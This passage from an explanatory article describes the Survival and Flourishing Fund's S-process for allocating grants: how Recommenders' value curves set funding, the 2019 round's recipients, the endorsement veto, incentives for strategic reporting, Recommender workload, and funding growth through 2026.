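The first $50,000 goes to X, because until then the next dollar to X is worth more than the first dollar to Y, which is worth 5. After that, the Recommender splits the money so that the next dollar is worth the same to either. Y's curve is half as steep, so Y receives two dollars for every one that goes to X. X ends up with about $53,300 and Y with about $6,700, and another dollar to either would be worth about 4.67.

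Only the relative sizes of a Recommender's own values matter. If this Recommender doubled every value, X and Y would receive the same amounts as before. Recommenders therefore don't have to agree on what a value of 10 means, and nobody gains influence by rating everything higher.

If a second Recommender joins who also has $60,000, values X at zero, and is willing to give Y up to $100,000, X receives slightly more money despite the second Recommender's objection. The second Recommender gives the whole $60,000 to Y, which makes a further dollar to Y less valuable to the first Recommender, who then gives the whole $60,000 to X.

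X would fail a majority vote because only one of the two Recommenders supports it. With six Recommenders, X could still get funding even if five of them voted against it.

SFF deliberately designed the S-process to favor projects that at least one Recommender was excited about, and warned that the results did not represent the group's average opinion. The argument for this is that an unusual project may have only one supporter who understands it, and a committee that needs broad agreement will tend to fund safe choices.

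But one mistaken enthusiast is also enough to get X funded if it is dangerous. Recommenders who consider X useless and those who consider it harmful both enter zero, so the curves don't distinguish between them. Opponents have to persuade the supporter or convince the Funders to give that person less money. Habryka told Chen that Funders in later rounds have also been able to defer to a "mean recommender", an artificial participant whose curves average everyone else's.

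### The round of late 2019

Six Recommenders took part in the last quarter of 2019. Five agreed to be named: Critch, Habryka, Alex Flint, Alex Zhu and Eric Rogstad. The Funders were Tallinn and SFF.

SFF published 29 grants to 20 recipients, worth $2.01 million. It provided $920,000 and Tallinn provided $1.09 million. Nine recipients got money from both, five from SFF alone and six from Tallinn alone. These were the largest combined sums:

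| Recipient | Work | SFF | Tallinn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longevity Research Institute | Research on aging | $160,000 | $140,000 | $300,000 |
| Ought | AI tools for reasoning | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| CFAR | Workshops on reasoning | $150,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Median Group | Research on global risks | $50,000 | $120,000 | $170,000 |
| Topos Institute | Applied mathematics | none | $150,000 | $150,000 |
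| Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters | Food supply after catastrophes | $10,000 | $130,000 | $140,000 |

The two Funders gave different amounts to the same organizations. Tallinn gave the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters thirteen times as much as SFF did, while SFF gave CFAR three times as much as Tallinn did. They may have trusted different Recommenders or adjusted the amounts at the end. SFF published neither the curves nor the unadjusted results, so outsiders can't tell how much of the outcome came from the formula.

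SFF's first round spread money much more widely than BERI's early grants had. CFAR's share fell from 73% of what BERI gave between September 2017 and March 2018 to 10% of this round. Neither MIRI nor FLI is among the recipients, although MIRI took in $100,000 on behalf of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. Eighteen of the 20 recipients were not on BERI's early list, and they received 89% of the money. They included a meditation project, a group promoting legal rights for nature, and an institute for building new cities with their own rules.

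The S-process probably helped widen the range of grants, since six people with separate budgets will usually support more varied projects than one director. But SFF had also invited charities to apply, which would have widened the field of candidates under any method. FLI had received money from SFF only a quarter earlier and may not have needed more. Most of BERI's later recipients are unknown, so its grantmaking may already have broadened before the hand-off.

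Critch and Habryka still had personal ties to CFAR, which Critch had co-founded and which was the legal home of Habryka's LessWrong. SFF did not say in its announcement whether either could direct money to CFAR. By 2021, Recommenders had to declare conflicts of interest and could not fund organizations with which they had a conflict, but other Recommenders still could.

### The veto over public endorsement

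Any Recommender in the 2019 round could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant. A Funder could still make the grant, but SFF would leave it off the published list. This kept Recommenders from seeming to approve of grants they opposed, but it also hid the most controversial grants from the public.

The 29 grants may therefore be an incomplete list. SFF described them as "most" of the endorsed recommendations and expected it might add others. It promised to eventually list all grants from its own account on its home page, endorsed or not, and the page currently shows the same 14 SFF grants for that quarter as the original announcement. SFF made no such promise about Tallinn's grants, so any missing vetoed grants are more likely to be his.

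SFF kept the veto in 2020. In the second round of 2021, the Recommenders unanimously gave it up, partly because not vetoing a grant could look like approving of it. SFF could then publish the full list without implying that every Recommender supported every grant.

The S-process's recommendations are advisory, so the Funders were also free to make grants it had not recommended. In a later example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's total for the second half of 2023 included a grant that Tallinn had made to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on his own initiative.

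### Honest curves and strategic ones

In the worked example, the first Recommender could spend more on X because someone else paid for Y. A Recommender who expects others to fund a good project may therefore be tempted to pretend to care less about it and save the money for a personal favorite. If several Recommenders do this, a project they all like may get too little funding.

Habryka answers that the Funder moves last and can read the Recommenders' notes, watch their discussions, and reduce the share of anyone who seems to be gaming the system. Mowshowitz, who has served as a Recommender four times, agrees that people can manipulate the process somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. He considers the process good enough that participants can be honest and expect a reasonable result.

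This safeguard depends on Funders paying attention. Habryka has since launched a separate platform that uses the S-process, and in *Lightcone Commons* (2026) he advises Funders to spend about 10 hours reading evaluations and watching debates, unless they already trust an evaluator. Choosing grants directly would take about 50 hours. A Funder who skips this review is relying on the Recommenders' honesty.

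Applicants can influence the curves too. Suppose a Recommender would rather keep money for a later round than spend it on anything worth less than 5. With the curve from the example, X would receive $50,000. If X persuades the Recommender that it could use up to $200,000, and the first dollar is still worth 10, the curve falls half as fast and X receives $100,000. X's grant doubles even though its work is no better. A Recommender can correct for this by bending the curve, but has to notice the problem first.

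### Too many applications

Mowshowitz's main complaint about the 2026 round was the workload. Recommenders had to deal with more than 200 applications, even after SFF filtered out those without an initial endorsement. SFF expected each Recommender to spend about 30 hours on the round, or nine minutes per application if they divided the time equally. In 2018, each member of BERI's three-person committee had spent about 28 minutes per application.

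Mowshowitz often spent much longer than 30 hours and still felt short of time. He wrote that nobody could keep so many applications in mind, and that the process "was clearly breaking down". Yet he viewed it positively overall. SFF had better software than before, including AI tools, and the applicants were strong enough that he would gladly have given his choices far more money.

*SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by another Recommender from that year, is harsher. It calls the experience slow and bad for both applicants and Recommenders, but judges the decisions "moderately good", estimating that they probably achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same budget. This is one person's estimate, though that person had little reason to flatter SFF.

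Habryka blamed part of the burden on SFF's rule that every Recommender had to look at every application. He told Chen that this was "insane" and that people should be able to stick to subjects they understood. A commenter on his launch post, who seemed to be involved in running SFF's rounds, replied that Recommenders only had to skim or familiarize themselves with all the applications, not evaluate each one. The rule gives unfamiliar applicants at least a brief look from every Recommender, which matters because one supporter is enough. But with 200 applications, even skimming takes much of the 30 hours.

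### Who sets the rules around the formula

Habryka was "generally very proud" of the S-process but thought SFF had become too cautious about which grants it allowed. His strongest example involved Speculation Grants, which selected individuals can award quickly from their own budgets, without waiting for the annual round. He said that in 2026 SFF blocked these grants to advocacy organizations after about 25 groups had been told to expect money. He guessed that the delayed grants were worth $3 million to $10 million.

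In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund guaranteed consideration in the main round only to applicants who had won a Speculation Grant, although Recommenders could add others. Applicants can't benefit from the S-process's openness to unusual projects if no Recommender reads their applications. Chen, who had applied to the fund, called its application the most complicated he had ever seen.

These objections concern SFF's management more than its allocation method. Habryka kept the method for Lightcone Commons but dropped the rules he disliked. His evaluators may ignore applications outside their expertise, applicants do not need a Speculation Grant, and no participant can block another Funder's grant. When two evaluators want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

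Mowshowitz and Habryka, the method's best-known commentators, are not neutral judges. Mowshowitz had accepted the gift from SFF's Initiative Committee and agreed to be an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Habryka helped build the S-process and now runs a platform that charges fees for using it. His organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, also received more than any other recipient in SFF's 2026 Main Round, about $3.2 million before matching pledges. These ties are a reason for more caution about their praise for the method, but they make their criticisms of SFF more persuasive, since both had reason to stay on good terms with it.

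### From $2 million to $64 million

SFF's rounds grew quickly but unevenly. The figures below combine each year's rounds and include some amounts that SFF expected to distribute but had not yet paid. The 2025 figure comes from SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025).

| Year | Rounds included | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Last quarter | $2.01 million |
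| 2020 | Two | $5.45 million |
| 2021 | Two | $19.37 million |
| 2022 | Two | $18.06 million |
| 2023 | Two | $42.29 million |
| 2024 | Two | $23.96 million |
| 2025 | One | $34.92 million |
| 2026 | Main Round only | $63.64 million |

The total for 2023 includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate program whose grants Tallinn asked SFF to add to its announcement. One of the two rounds in 2024 was limited to hardware for verifying how people use AI chips. By 2025 SFF had also divided its twelve Recommenders into three tracks (general, fairness and freedom), according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

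SFF had expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million in the 2026 Main Round, but the final figure was $63.64 million, about 32 times the total for the last quarter of 2019. Much of the increase came from Dustin Moskovitz, who joined Tallinn as a funder. The grants on SFF's home page add up to about $29 million from Moskovitz and $25 million from Tallinn, plus about $9 million in matching pledges, which SFF lists beside Tallinn's amounts.

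SFF's call for 2026 applications named only Tallinn as the Funder, so Moskovitz apparently joined later. The S-process makes joining late fairly easy, because a new Funder can see how the Recommenders would allocate the money before deciding how much to give.
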